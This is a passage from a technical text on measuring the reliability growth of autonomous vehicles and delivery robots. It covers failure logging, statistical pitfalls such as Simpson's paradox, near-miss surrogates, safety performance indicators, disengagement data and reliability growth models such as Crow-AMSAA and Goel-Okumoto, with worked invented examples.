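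The first fatal collision between a self-driving vehicle and a pedestrian shows how hard such a diagnosis can be. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. That June, Sparrow and colleagues could only suggest that the software might have misclassified her as something harmless, misjudged her position, or predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Official investigators later reconstructed the sequence, which *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) recounts. The vehicle first detected her 5.2 seconds before impact and classified her as a stationary vehicle. It also predicted her path incorrectly, but that alone does not show whether the prediction component was faulty or had received the wrong label. Engineers with a full log can rerun the component with the correct label to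 see whether the error goes away.

The log also has to record entries often enough to capture brief failures. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated crash of Apollo, Baidu's open driving system. Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path around them, then failed to detect them for a few frames and planned a new path as if nobody were there. It detected the pedestrian again too late to avoid the collision. An engineer who looked only at the last plan would blame the planner, and a log with one entry per second could easily miss the gap in detection.

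Components in such systems often run ten times a second, and some run a hundred times. At the higher rate, one component produces 72 million log entries in 200 hours of driving. The Department of Defense lists data overload, added complexity and the expense of building it in as drawbacks of cognitive instrumentation, and cautions that the logs may still not be enough to explain what an AI component did. A practical compromise is to keep everything from the minute around each failure, plus a random sample of ordinary driving for comparison.

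Tate and Sparrow also expect an organisational obstacle, because vendors may see instrumentation as an attempt to get trade secrets the customer has not paid for. A customer who wants a growth record should therefore settle access to internal data in the contract.

Even with complete access, the engineers cannot find a tree in the logs if the robot never detected it, so the detection requirement needs an independent record of which trees were there. The engineers might survey the trees along certain streets or have people label a sample of the video. Without such a check, they could mistake a version that misses more trees for one that drove through a town with fewer trees.

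### A check that became part of the product

Engineers sometimes find an oracle so useful that they build it into the system. Tate and colleagues describe a case from the Boeing 787, whose transponder broadcasts aircraft data in packets. An oracle scored whether the packet boundaries lined up correctly. The developers built this check into the software routine that handled misaligned packets, but they set no standard for the routine's performance and did not monitor it during testing. As a result, they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

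Something similar could easily happen with the delivery robot. Suppose testers have a program that flags any moment when the robot is about to hit something, and the engineers connect it to the brakes. In 200 hours, the planner steers towards a tree 20 times and the new emergency brake prevents 18 collisions, leaving two. In the next release, the planner steers towards a tree 60 times and an improved brake prevents 58. The log again shows two collisions in 200 hours, although the planner now steers towards a tree three times as often and the robot depends heavily on its brake.

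Building in the check was sensible, but the check is a new component that needs its own requirements and an oracle outside it. The engineers should count how often the robot's brake fires, fires without cause, and fires too late. Tate and colleagues also advise keeping an oracle's instruments in place until developers have made the case that the system meets the requirement.

### What the log has to hold

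A failure report typically gives the date, the place and a description of what happened. This is enough to investigate the failure but not to compare versions, which also requires information about all the driving in which nothing happened. A few rules cover most of what an assessor will later need:

- Give a new version number to any change that could affect behaviour, including retrained models, new maps, different sensors and altered settings.
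- Log exposure for every run, including runs that the testers cut short and hours in which a person had control, and mark those hours separately.
- Record light, weather, street type and crowding for all driving. If the log notes rain only when something goes wrong, nobody can calculate a failure rate in the rain.
- Decide in advance what counts as one event. A robot that bumps the same lamp post three times in ten seconds has had either one collision or three, and the answer must not vary between versions.
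- Store the version of the oracle with each score, and keep enough raw data to score old runs again.

### How a record goes wrong

The most obvious problem is a changed definition. Suppose 8 of version 1's 20 collisions were light brushes against hedges, and the maker then decides that hedges are not fixed objects. An identical robot would log 12 collisions over the next 200 hours, an apparent improvement of 40%. If the raw data still exist, the engineers can apply the new definition to the old runs and get 12 for both. If not, they can score the next few releases under both definitions to learn how the two compare. Tate and colleagues warn that changed requirements can invalidate arguments developers have made for a system, so developers who change a definition may have to revisit those arguments as well as correct the chart.

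Errors in exposure are harder to spot because they involve no failures. Suppose a faulty upload loses a quarter of the driving hours from version 1's robots, while staff report every collision by hand. The log shows 20 collisions in 150 hours, or 0.133 per hour, when the true rate is 0.1. Version 2 fixes the upload and changes nothing else, and the collision rate appears to fall by 25%. It is just as easy to overcount hours. If the new software counts time parked outside the shop as driving, the rate falls again.

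Mixing simulation with real driving causes a similar problem. Suppose the robot has 40 collisions per 1,000 hours on the street but only 10 in a simulator, where the pavements are tidier. With 200 street hours and 1,800 simulated hours, the combined rate is 13 per 1,000 hours. If the maker runs the same robot for 9,800 simulated hours instead, with the same 200 street hours, the combined rate drops to 10.6 even though the robot hasn't changed.

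The difference between simulation and reality also varies by requirement. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for removing debris from orbit, with 20 formal requirements, such as choosing a grasping point, avoiding collisions and applying the right force. Software monitors detected deliberately introduced faults, but the physical hardware could not meet some requirements that the system seemed to satisfy in simulation. The record should therefore include simulated runs in a separate column.

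### When the average improves and the driving gets worse

A change in operating conditions can reverse the apparent trend in reliability even when every log entry is correct. Suppose an autonomous truck must keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. Version 1 breaks this rule 10 times per 1,000 miles in town and once per 1,000 miles on the highway. Version 2 is 10% worse on both, at 11 and 1.1. Each version drives 100,000 miles, but the operator wins a long-distance contract between versions, so the share of miles driven in town falls from 80% to 20%. The overall rate therefore falls from 8.2 to about 3.1 violations per 1,000 miles, even though version 2 performs worse on both kinds of road.

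| | Urban miles | Urban violations | Highway miles | Highway violations | Pooled rate per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 80,000 | 800 | 20,000 | 20 | 8.2 |
| Version 2 | 20,000 | 220 | 80,000 | 88 | 3.08 |

The pooled rate falls by 62%, although version 2 is worse on both kinds of road. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. More data would not remove the reversal, because the pooled rates really are different. The drop is already about 15 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so an ordinary significance test would strongly support the wrong conclusion that the truck's driving had improved.

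The simplest correction is to stratify, which means comparing urban miles with urban miles and highway miles with highway miles. An assessor who needs a single figure can instead reweight both versions to the same mix of roads. With 80% urban driving, version 2's rate would be 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 9.02, against 8.2 for version 1. With 20% urban driving, it would be 3.08, against 2.8. Version 2's rate is 10% higher in both cases.

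Reweighting makes the comparison fairer but less precise. Version 2 drove only 20,000 urban miles, so under version 1's mix each of its urban violations counts four times as much as in the pooled figure. The difference between 9.02 and 8.2 is only about 1.2 standard errors. These data provide no good evidence of improvement and some weak evidence of decline. If version 2 had not driven in town at all, reweighting could not have supplied its urban violation rate.

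The choice of mix did not matter here because both rates rose by the same proportion. If version 2 instead had 12 violations per 1,000 miles in town and 0.5 on the highway, it would be worse than version 1 for an operator that drives 80% of its miles in town (9.7 violations per 1,000 miles against 8.2) and better for one that drives 5% in town (about 1.1 against 1.45). The weights should therefore match the system's expected operational profile, and the assessor should fix them before seeing the results.

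The system itself causes some changes in the mix of roads, and correcting for those would hide a real gain. If version 2's planner had cut the urban share by finding highway routes between the same warehouses, there would be fewer violations per delivery even though the truck follows too closely more often on every type of road. The rate per delivery measures the result for customers, and engineers can use the rates by road type to find what they still have to repair.

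## What trends in low-level requirements say about serious failures

Late detections and near misses are far more common than injuries, so engineers can see a trend in them much sooner. They need other evidence to show that fewer late detections also mean fewer injuries.

### How many failures it takes to see an improvement

Suppose a new version fails half as often as the old one and both drive the same distance. The engineers want a test that detects the improvement 80% of the time. If the two versions fail at the same rate, the test should find a difference, in either direction, only 5% of the time.

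Let *m* be the number of failures they expect from the old version, so that they expect *m*/2 from the new one. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate within each version, the logarithm of the ratio between the two counts has a standard error of about √(1/m + 2/m), or √(3/m). A 5% two-sided test reports a difference when the estimate lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true value must lie a further 0.84 standard errors out. The true ratio is 2, so

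ln 2 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(3/m)

m = 3 × 2.80² / (ln 2)² ≈ 49.

If the old version breaks a requirement once per 100 miles, each version has to drive 4,900 miles. If the old version breaks it once per million miles, each has to drive 49 million miles. Detecting a smaller improvement takes many more failures. To detect a 20% fall in the failure rate, the engineers would need about 354 failures from the old version.

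This limit affects even very large fleets. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company's published comparison with human drivers implies about 183 crashes with a reported injury over that distance, and about three with a serious injury or death. At those rates, detecting that a new software version had halved the crash rate would take about 73 million miles per version for injury crashes and more than 4 billion for serious ones.

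### From violations to serious failures

A simple sum connects the frequent events to the rare ones. For each kind of violation, multiply its rate by the probability that one such violation escalates into a serious failure, then add the results:

serious-failure rate = v₁q₁ + v₂q₂ + v₃q₃ + …

Here *v* is a violation rate and *q* is an escalation probability. For the delivery robot, let a serious failure be an injury to a person, and suppose three kinds of violation can lead to an injury. If several violations precede the same injury, the engineers assign the injury to the first violation so that they count it only once.

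| Violation | Violations per 100,000 hours | Chance that one leads to an injury | Injuries per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes within 30 cm of a pedestrian | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Brakes late for a pedestrian | 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| Crosses a side street too close to an oncoming car | 20 | 1 in 50 | 0.4 |
| All | 11,020 | | 1.0 |

Halving the close passes reduces total violations by 45% but injuries by only 5%, while halving the bad crossings barely changes total violations but reduces injuries by 20%. A chart of total violations would therefore be nearly useless for tracking injuries.

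Separate charts can mislead too. Suppose an update halves late braking, from 1,000 cases to 500, but removes only cases at walking pace, which never hurt anyone. All the dangerous cases remain among half as many violations, so the escalation probability doubles and late braking still causes 0.5 injuries per 100,000 hours. Engineers are quite likely to fix the harmless cases first if those are the most common.

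The sum also leaves out accidents with no logged violation beforehand. If the robot's vision model fails to detect a child lying on the pavement, the log will show normal driving until the impact. If such accidents add 0.5 injuries per 100,000 hours, the true rate is 1.5, and eliminating all three violations would still leave a third of the injuries.

A fall in violations supports a claim about injuries only if there is reason to think that violations have not become more likely to escalate. Estimating the escalation probability directly requires some injuries, but engineers can collect useful evidence without them by recording the robot's speed each time it brakes late.

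### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to connect their measurements to a safety case, an argument supported by evidence that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), these measurements are meant to reveal when protections planned during design are not working in use.

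Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, gives a strict definition of safety performance indicators in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). An indicator consists of a measured quantity and a threshold, and it must bear on a specific claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. A measure of how smoothly a car corners doesn't qualify unless some safety claim depends on it.

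The escalation sum is one way to set a threshold. If the robot's safety case allows 0.5 injuries per 100,000 hours from late braking, and one late braking in 2,000 causes an injury, the robot may brake late at most 1,000 times per 100,000 hours. This threshold is only as accurate as the one-in-2,000 figure, so the safety case should include the evidence for that figure.

Some indicators track escalation directly. In *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020), Koopman recommends recording how often backup systems have to act and how often they succeed. Suppose a safety case assumes that a robot's emergency brake works 99% of the time, but in use it works only 90%. Ten times as many dangerous approaches get past the brake, although the number of approaches hasn't changed. Koopman also describes a car with two redundant computers, one of which crashes every ten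 minutes, although the safety case assumed it would crash once a year. The other computer keeps the car going, so a passenger could ride all day without noticing the failures.

When incidents are rare, a single one does not show whether the system has crossed its threshold. Koopman gives the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres, which an assessor has to check against the history of the whole fleet. A fleet whose true incident rate equals this budget has a 26% chance of two or more incidents in 100 million kilometres, but only a 2% chance of four or more.

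### Near misses and crashes among human drivers

Most of the evidence on whether near misses predict crashes comes from people driving ordinary cars. In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, researchers at Virginia Tech used cameras and motion sensors fitted to cars to record everyday driving. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) analysed 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes from that study. It defined a near-crash as a situation in which someone had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a collision.

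Guo and colleagues found that drivers who had more near-crashes also had more crashes. In a regression across drivers, each additional near-crash was associated with a 23% higher crash frequency. Conditions that produced many near-crashes generally produced many crashes too, but the ratio between the two differed significantly with traffic density, road surface and whether the road was curved. The study found no significant difference in the ratio by weather, lighting, or the driver's age or sex, though 68 crashes divided among several groups were too few to detect any but a large one.

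The drivers' reactions just before impact matter more for autonomous systems. In 9 of the 14 crashes that began as a conflict with the vehicle ahead, the driver did not react at all. In the 377 near-crashes of the same kind, every driver reacted. Guo and colleagues did not consider this difference an obstacle because they were comparing risk factors such as drowsiness, and the driver's reaction was not one of them. They did find that adding near-crashes to the data made risk factors look less dangerous than crashes alone suggested. An autonomous system's reaction is central to its growth record because a software update can change it. A log of emergency manoeuvres would contain all 377 near-crashes but give no warning of the nine crashes in which the driver did nothing.

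*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) graded the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a later and larger driving study. It supports using near-crashes to study crashes of moderate and high severity, but leaves the most extreme crashes, which a safety case most needs to rule out, to future research.

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) tested a cruder precursor on a much larger scale. It compared hard braking, measured through Google's Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes on individual stretches of road in Virginia and California. Roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, after adjustment for road type, ramps and number of lanes. The association was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If these are powers of the hard-braking rate, as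 the model's logarithmic form suggests, a road with half the hard braking would have about 15% fewer crashes in Virginia and 1% fewer in California. Both results are statistically significant, but the Californian one would barely help predict crashes.

The comparison is also between places, whereas a growth record compares software versions. A badly designed junction causes both hard braking and crashes, so places with more of one tend to have more of the other. But software that brakes hard less often won't necessarily crash less often. An update that made the robot slower to recognise danger could reduce hard braking and increase collisions.

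### Extrapolating from near misses to collisions

Extreme value methods use how close each near miss came to a collision, as well as how many there were. They usually measure closeness by time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. A value of zero is a collision. Analysts keep only the conflicts in which this time fell below a threshold *u*, fit a curve to how far below it they went, and extend the curve to zero. With the generalised Pareto distribution, the usual choice, the probability that a conflict below the threshold is a collision is

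(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ describes the spread of the values and ξ describes how quickly the curve thins out towards the extreme.

Suppose the robot has 500 conflicts with a time to collision under one second, and a fit gives σ = 0.3 and ξ = −0.2. The formula gives a collision probability of about 0.4% per conflict, or two expected collisions in that period. The expected number would be five if ξ were −0.15 but 0.4 if ξ were −0.25, so a modest error in this parameter can change the answer by a factor of more than ten.

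*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports that earlier applications to ordinary driving gave results consistent with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than conventional hypothesis tests. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (2026) gives a clearer idea of the accuracy. Liu, Prato and Markkula simulated an hour of morning traffic five times at each of five Leeds junctions, using a driver behaviour model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They then extrapolated from the simulated conflicts and compared the results with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023.

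Analysing each simulated hour separately and averaging the results gave five predictions that all fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the real crash rates. Pooling the hours before fitting the curve gave three that did, and a standard rule-based traffic simulator gave none. The five matches are weak evidence for the method, because each junction had only one to eight crashes in three years and the intervals are therefore very wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five.

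Liu and colleagues also counted collisions in the simulator and got more than 47,000 crashes a year at a junction that really had fewer than three. The simulator reproduced near misses much better than crashes, probably because its training data contained many near misses and hardly any crashes.

Extrapolating from near misses to collisions assumes that collisions are the extreme end of the same distribution. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* used extreme value statistics to check the 100-Car data for bias in how researchers select near-crashes. It found a severe discrepancy for near-crashes in which a car almost hit the vehicle in front. Most drivers who crashed in this kind of conflict had not reacted, which suggests that many of the crashes were not simply near misses that went slightly further.

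### The dispute over fixed ratios

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. If a fixed ratio like this held for a fleet of autonomous vehicles, its operator could estimate the number of serious crashes from the number of minor ones. Koopman objects that this works only if the ratio is known. The ratio is known for human drivers but may be different for self-driving cars.

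The best test would compare an automated fleet's near misses with its later crashes, version by version, but such published comparisons are hard to find. Waymo's figures allow a rougher check, using crashes of different severity. By those figures, its vehicles had about 60 injury crashes for each serious one, compared with about 18 in the human benchmark. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious crashes, but there were about three.

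Because it rests on only three crashes, Waymo's ratio has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 21 to 300. The human benchmark is also uneven, because Waymo increased the count of injury crashes to allow for unreported ones but did not adjust the count of serious crashes. Without that increase, the human ratio would be about 12, so the adjustment cannot explain the gap.

A difference in the kinds of crash probably explains some of it. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found a similar contrast when it compared crashes that US operators reported to the federal regulator with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Single-vehicle crashes made up 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes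 Jang counted as reportable. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

Injuries per crash may also depend on whether the car is carrying passengers. In Jang's sample of 167 driverless crashes, someone was injured in 44% of those with a passenger in the driverless car and 14% of those without one. Trips with passengers may differ in route, time and speed, so the passengers themselves may not account for the whole difference. Still, if a fleet began carrying more people, its injuries per crash could rise without any change to the software. An operator therefore has reason to recheck its own fleet's ratio, as well as to distrust one based on human drivers.

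### Why disengagements can fall without safety improving

Companies that test self-driving cars with a safety driver on board have long reported disengagements, in which control passes from the software to the driver. Disengagements are frequent enough to show a trend, and Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models to Waymo's disengagement data to help plan tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that the same data should not be used to measure safety.

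A disengagement depends on the driver as well as the car. Drivers sometimes take over because the ride is uncomfortable or because they don't trust the car in unfamiliar traffic, even when the car could have handled the situation. Sometimes neither the driver nor the software detects a dangerous mistake, luck prevents a crash, and the log shows no disengagement. As the software improves, drivers tend to trust it more and watch it less closely, so the frequency of both kinds of error changes over time.

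Suppose the first version of a car makes 20 dangerous mistakes in 100,000 miles. The driver corrects 18 of them and takes over another 42 times unnecessarily, for a total of 60 disengagements. The second version rides more smoothly but makes just as many dangerous mistakes. Its driver, now more relaxed, corrects 14 of them and takes over unnecessarily 12 times. Disengagements have fallen 57%, from 60 to 26, but the software is no safer, and uncorrected mistakes have risen from two to six.

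Publishing the figure can make the problem worse. Zhao and colleagues warn that it gives companies an incentive to improve their number by asking drivers to intervene less. Backup systems raise a similar difficulty even without a human driver. An automatic brake that catches 95% of one version's mistakes may catch a smaller share of the next version's, because the remaining mistakes are of different kinds.

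Disengagements would be more informative if reviewers used the same rule for every version to decide whether each one had prevented a dangerous situation. Simulating the next few seconds without the takeover would help them judge. Koopman would also separate ordinary software bugs from surprises, meaning situations the requirements didn't cover, and track how often new surprises arise. In the example, reviewers who discarded the needless takeovers would get 18 for the first version and 14 for the second. That still looks like a 22% improvement, because the reviewers have not yet looked for mistakes that nobody corrected.

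To find the dangerous mistakes that drivers did not correct, the company has to search the driving in which no one took over. A random tenth of it would probably contain at most one of the eight uncorrected mistakes from the two versions, so a program has to search the whole log for close approaches and sudden manoeuvres by other road users. The company also needs to know whether its drivers are still paying attention. If it can estimate what share of dangerous mistakes they catch in each version, it can correct the count. For example, if drivers caught 18 mistakes in one version and 14 in the other, at rates of 90% and 70%, the estimated total is 20 for both.

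## Fitting a growth curve to the record

Once the failures and exposure of successive versions are comparable, engineers can ask whether the failure rate is falling and how low it is now. For example, in a new 1,000-hour stretch of the delivery robot's log, during which the engineers repaired faults as they found them, the robot hit fixed objects at 10, 25, 60, 110, 190, 300, 420, 580, 760 and 950 hours. If several robots had shared the driving, each figure would be the total hours they had all driven up to that collision.

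Ten collisions in 1,000 hours is an average of one every 100 hours. The last four gaps between collisions were all longer than that, so the average probably understates the robot's current reliability.

### Testing for a trend

Gaps can lengthen by luck, so the first step is to test whether a constant failure rate could explain the record. With a constant rate, the collisions would fall at random over the period, and their average time would be close to 500 hours. Here it is 340.5. The Laplace test expresses the difference in standard errors. For *n* failures in an observation period *T*,

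U = (average failure time − T/2) / (T/√(12n)) = (340.5 − 500) / 91.3 ≈ −1.75.

A negative value means that failures cluster early, as they do when a system improves. A robot with a constant failure rate would produce a value of −1.75 or lower about 4% of the time, and a value at least that far from zero in either direction about 8% of the time.

A second common test is called the Military Handbook test in Lindqvist's course slides, *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis* (2014). Its statistic is twice the sum of ln(T/tᵢ), where tᵢ is the time of each failure, and equals 35.8 for the robot. If the failure rate were constant, a value at least this high would occur 1.6% of the time, and an equally unusual value in either direction would occur 3.2% of the time.

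At the usual 5% level, a two-sided Military Handbook test finds a significant trend, but a two-sided Laplace test does not. The Military Handbook test uses logarithms, which give more weight to the very early collisions, at 10 and 25 hours. Engineers should choose the test before they see the data, because anyone who runs both can report whichever result suits them. Ten failures are also too few for a nonsignificant result to be good evidence that there is no trend.

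### The power-law model

If there is a trend, the next step is to describe it with a curve. The usual choice is Crow's power-law model, also called Crow-AMSAA. It gives the expected number of failures by time *t* as

N(t) = λt^β,

and the failure rate at that moment as the slope of this curve, λβt^(β−1). When β is below 1, the rate falls and reliability grows. When β equals 1, the rate is constant, and above 1 the system is getting worse.

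The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for managers and analysts, gives the standard estimates:

β = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ) = 10 / 17.92 ≈ 0.56

λ = n / T^β ≈ 0.21

The failure rate at the end of the period simplifies to βn/T, or 0.0056 per hour. Its inverse, about 179 hours, is the mean time between failures for the robot as it stood at 1,000 hours, compared with an average of 100 hours over the whole period. If the engineers make no changes after that point, the model's failure rate stays constant.

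Duane's straight line comes from the same equation. Dividing time by the expected number of failures gives t/N(t) = t^(1−β)/λ, and taking logarithms gives

log(t/N) = (1 − β) log t − log λ.

The cumulative mean time between failures therefore rises along a straight line on log-log paper, with slope 1 − β, which is 0.44 for the robot. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* puts the slope for nearly all improvement tests between 0.3, for a minimally effective test, and 0.6, which is close to the best that engineers have achieved. The Defense Department's historical average for systems measured by time or distance is 0.34. A slope of 0.44 means that doubling the total exposure raises the mean time between failures by about 36%, as long as the engineers keep finding and repairing faults at the same pace.

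The plot is useful for spotting curvature, but its left-hand end depends on very few failures. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* reproduces part of a 56-failure record that Crow used to illustrate growth. The cumulative failure rate falls from 1.43 to 0.15 by the seventh failure, but the starting value is based on a single failure at time 0.7. The first seven failures took 47.5 units of time, a rate of 0.147, and the next 43 came at an only slightly lower rate of 0.135.

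The robot's fit has a similar weakness. If its first collision had come at 1 hour instead of 10, the estimate of its current mean time between failures would rise from 179 hours to 202, even though its recent driving would be the same.

### How much ten failures can show

Wheeler (1990), in *Reliability Growth Modeling Analysis of the Space Shuttle Main Engines*, tabulates confidence intervals for the current mean time between failures under this model. For a test that ends at a fixed time with ten failures, the 90% interval runs from 0.476 to 2.575 times the estimate. For the robot, that is 85 to 461 hours, and the lower end is below the simple average of 100 hours.

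The interval narrows slowly as failures accumulate. With the same estimate of 179 hours, Wheeler's factors give:

| Failures in the record | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 63 to 809 hours |
| 10 | 85 to 461 hours |
| 30 | 117 to 292 hours |
| 100 | 142 to 230 hours |

As reliability improves, the extra failures take longer to collect. On the fitted curve, the robot would have its thirtieth collision at about 7,200 hours. The exponent is as uncertain as the current rate, with a 90% interval from 0.30 (excellent progress) to 0.88 (hardly any).

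NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* corrects the exponent for a small statistical bias, which changes the robot's estimates to 0.50 and 199 hours. Its approximate 90% interval, 86 to 448 hours, is nearly the same as Wheeler's. The correction matters little compared with the shortage of data, but switching formulas partway through a record would show a false 11% improvement.

All these intervals assume that the power law is the right model. A standard check, the Cramér–von Mises test, compares the actual failure times with those the curve predicts. The test statistic for the robot's record is 0.013, far below the roughly 0.2 at which engineers would reject the model. But the record is invented, real records seldom fit this closely, and many other curves would also fit its ten failures.

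### When improvement comes in steps

The robot improves when its maker releases a repair, but the power law models it as improving with every hour of driving. The National Academies panel lists this mismatch among the model's theoretical problems. The approximation is reasonable when there are many small repairs, but according to the Defense Department's handbook, the model will not fit if reliability jumps and should be used only within a single test phase.

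The three early versions of the robot show how large the error can be. They had 20, 8 and 2 collisions in 200 hours each. Fitting the power law to those counts gives an exponent of about 0.35 and expected collisions of 20.3, 5.7 and 4.0. The model therefore puts version 3's mean time between failures at about 50 hours, when the true value in that example was 100. The curve smoothed over two large repairs and understated the improvement from the second. A bad release would have caused the opposite error, because the good years before it would have made the current version look more reliable than it was.

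When a few large repairs account for most of the improvement, it is more honest to report a separate rate for each version, even though each rate has a wider confidence interval. The panel suspects that many programmes use growth models only to draw a curve through their data, and doubts that the models are any better than ordinary regression for that purpose.

### Projecting what repairs will achieve

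The methods so far are for tracking, which estimates how reliable the system is now. Projection estimates how reliable it will be after engineers install planned repairs. It requires a fix effectiveness factor for each repair, which is the fraction by which the repair reduces that fault's failure rate. In the military programmes the handbook draws on, the factor averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, though the handbook adds that software repairs may be more effective.

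The obvious way to project reliability after repairs is to discount past failures by how effective each repair should be. The handbook gives a simulated example in which a system fails 42 times in 400 hours, a mean time between failures of 9.5 hours. Engineers decide not to address the causes of 10 failures. The other 32 come from 16 faults that they will repair, and they expect a repair to eliminate 72% of a fault's failures on average. Applying each fault's own percentage leaves 7.8 of the 32 failures. Adding the 10 unaddressed failures gives 17.8 in 400 hours, or a projected 22.5 hours between failures.

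That figure is too optimistic because it leaves out fixable faults that have not yet caused a failure. Engineers cannot repair these faults until they appear, so their failure rate will not fall. Crow's projection model estimates their combined failure rate from the rate at which new faults were appearing at the end of the test, which was 0.032 per hour in this example. It multiplies this rate by the average effectiveness of the fixes and adds the result to the discounted failure rate, which lowers the projection to 14.8 hours.

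The 22.5 hours is still useful as a ceiling. It estimates what the system would reach if engineers eventually found every fixable fault and repaired each one equally well. The handbook calls this the growth potential, and gives a simple formula for it when planning:

growth potential = initial mean time between failures / (1 − MS × d),

where *MS* is the share of the initial failure rate that engineers intend to address and *d* is the average fix effectiveness. If they address 95% of it with an effectiveness of 0.70, the system can reach only about three times its initial mean time between failures. The power law has no such ceiling, so a growth curve can promise more than the repairs could ever deliver.

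CSIAC's *Handbook of Software Reliability and Security Testing Part 2* (2013) describes a related measure of maturity, the share of the initial fixable failure rate that comes from faults testing has already found. In version 1 of the robot, the trunk and corner faults caused 90 of every 100 collisions. Finding those two faults would bring the measure to 90%, even with half the faults still undiscovered. *Methodology for Evaluating Reliability Growth Programs of Discrete Systems* (Hall, 2008) develops similar measures and projections for systems that either pass or fail each trial. These would suit a record of deliveries better than one of driving hours.

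Engineers often estimate fix effectiveness by judgement, and they tend to rate their own repairs favourably. The panel concludes that a projection has limited credibility as proof of compliance when measured reliability falls well short of the requirement. The obvious remedy is to drive the repaired version and measure its reliability directly.

### Planning curves

Before testing begins, managers can draw a planning curve, which sets reliability targets for each stage of development. The curve starts at the expected initial reliability and rises to a goal, usually in steps that match the planned repair periods. In the Defense Department's historical data, the initial mean time between failures averaged 30% of the goal. A plan that starts far below 30% needs unusually good repairs or much more testing.

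The handbook shows how to judge whether a project has fallen behind. One plan aims for 70 hours between failures after 1,875 hours of testing, with a growth slope of 0.25. A project on this plan should reach about 60 hours between failures by the 1,000-hour mark. Of 2,500 simulated projects that followed the plan exactly, a fifth had estimates of about 46 hours or less at that point. With the alarm threshold set there, a project exactly on plan has a one-in-five chance of triggering it. A project far behind plan may also, by chance, have an estimate above the threshold.

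Ellner and Mioduski (1992) showed that when a growth test has to demonstrate a requirement at a given confidence level, the chances of passing a bad system or failing a good one depend only on the expected number of failures and on how far the final mean time between failures exceeds the requirement. A longer test with no more expected failures is therefore no better at distinguishing good systems from bad ones, and a maker who aims only to meet the requirement will probably fail to demonstrate it.

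### What software models assume about faults

The power law describes failures but not the faults that cause them. Software engineers developed models that describe both, and three well-known ones make quite different assumptions.

The Goel–Okumoto model, from 1979, assumes that a system has a finite number of faults, that each is equally likely to cause the next failure, and that engineers remove a fault perfectly once it causes one. The expected number of failures by time *t* is N(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)), which levels off at *a*, the expected total number of faults. NIST presents the same curve as the exponential law and recommends trying it when a Duane plot bends.

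The Musa–Okumoto model, from 1984, assumes that each failure and its repair reduce the failure rate by the same percentage, so early repairs reduce it most in absolute terms. The expected number of failures by time t is N(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + r₀θt), where r₀ is the initial failure rate and θ sets the size of the reduction. N(t) rises without limit, but more and more slowly.

Fitting both to the robot's ten collisions gives very different pictures:

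| Model | Current mean time between failures | Expected failures in the next 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 179 hours | 4.7 |
| Musa–Okumoto | 288 hours | 2.5 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 329 hours | 1.3 |

The data can barely distinguish between the three models. The best-fitting model, Musa–Okumoto, makes this record only about twice as likely as the worst, Goel–Okumoto, does. An engineer who picks a model for convenience can therefore nearly double the robot's apparent reliability. Data from the next 1,000 hours would make it easier to tell the models apart, since their forecasts differ by more than a factor of three.

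The Littlewood–Verrall model, from 1973, treats the effect of each repair as uncertain. After each repair, the system gets a new failure rate drawn at random from a distribution that shifts as repairs accumulate. If the shift is downwards, the rate tends to fall, but any single repair can raise it, for example when an engineer fixes one bug and introduces a worse one.

### When the repair is retraining

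The handbook's projection models assume that failure modes occur independently and that attempted repairs introduce no new ones. Retraining the vision model to recognise bare trunks conflicts with both assumptions because it changes the model's behaviour on every image. By contrast, a programmer who fixes the robot's timing bug changes a few lines of code and can usually tell what else depends on them.

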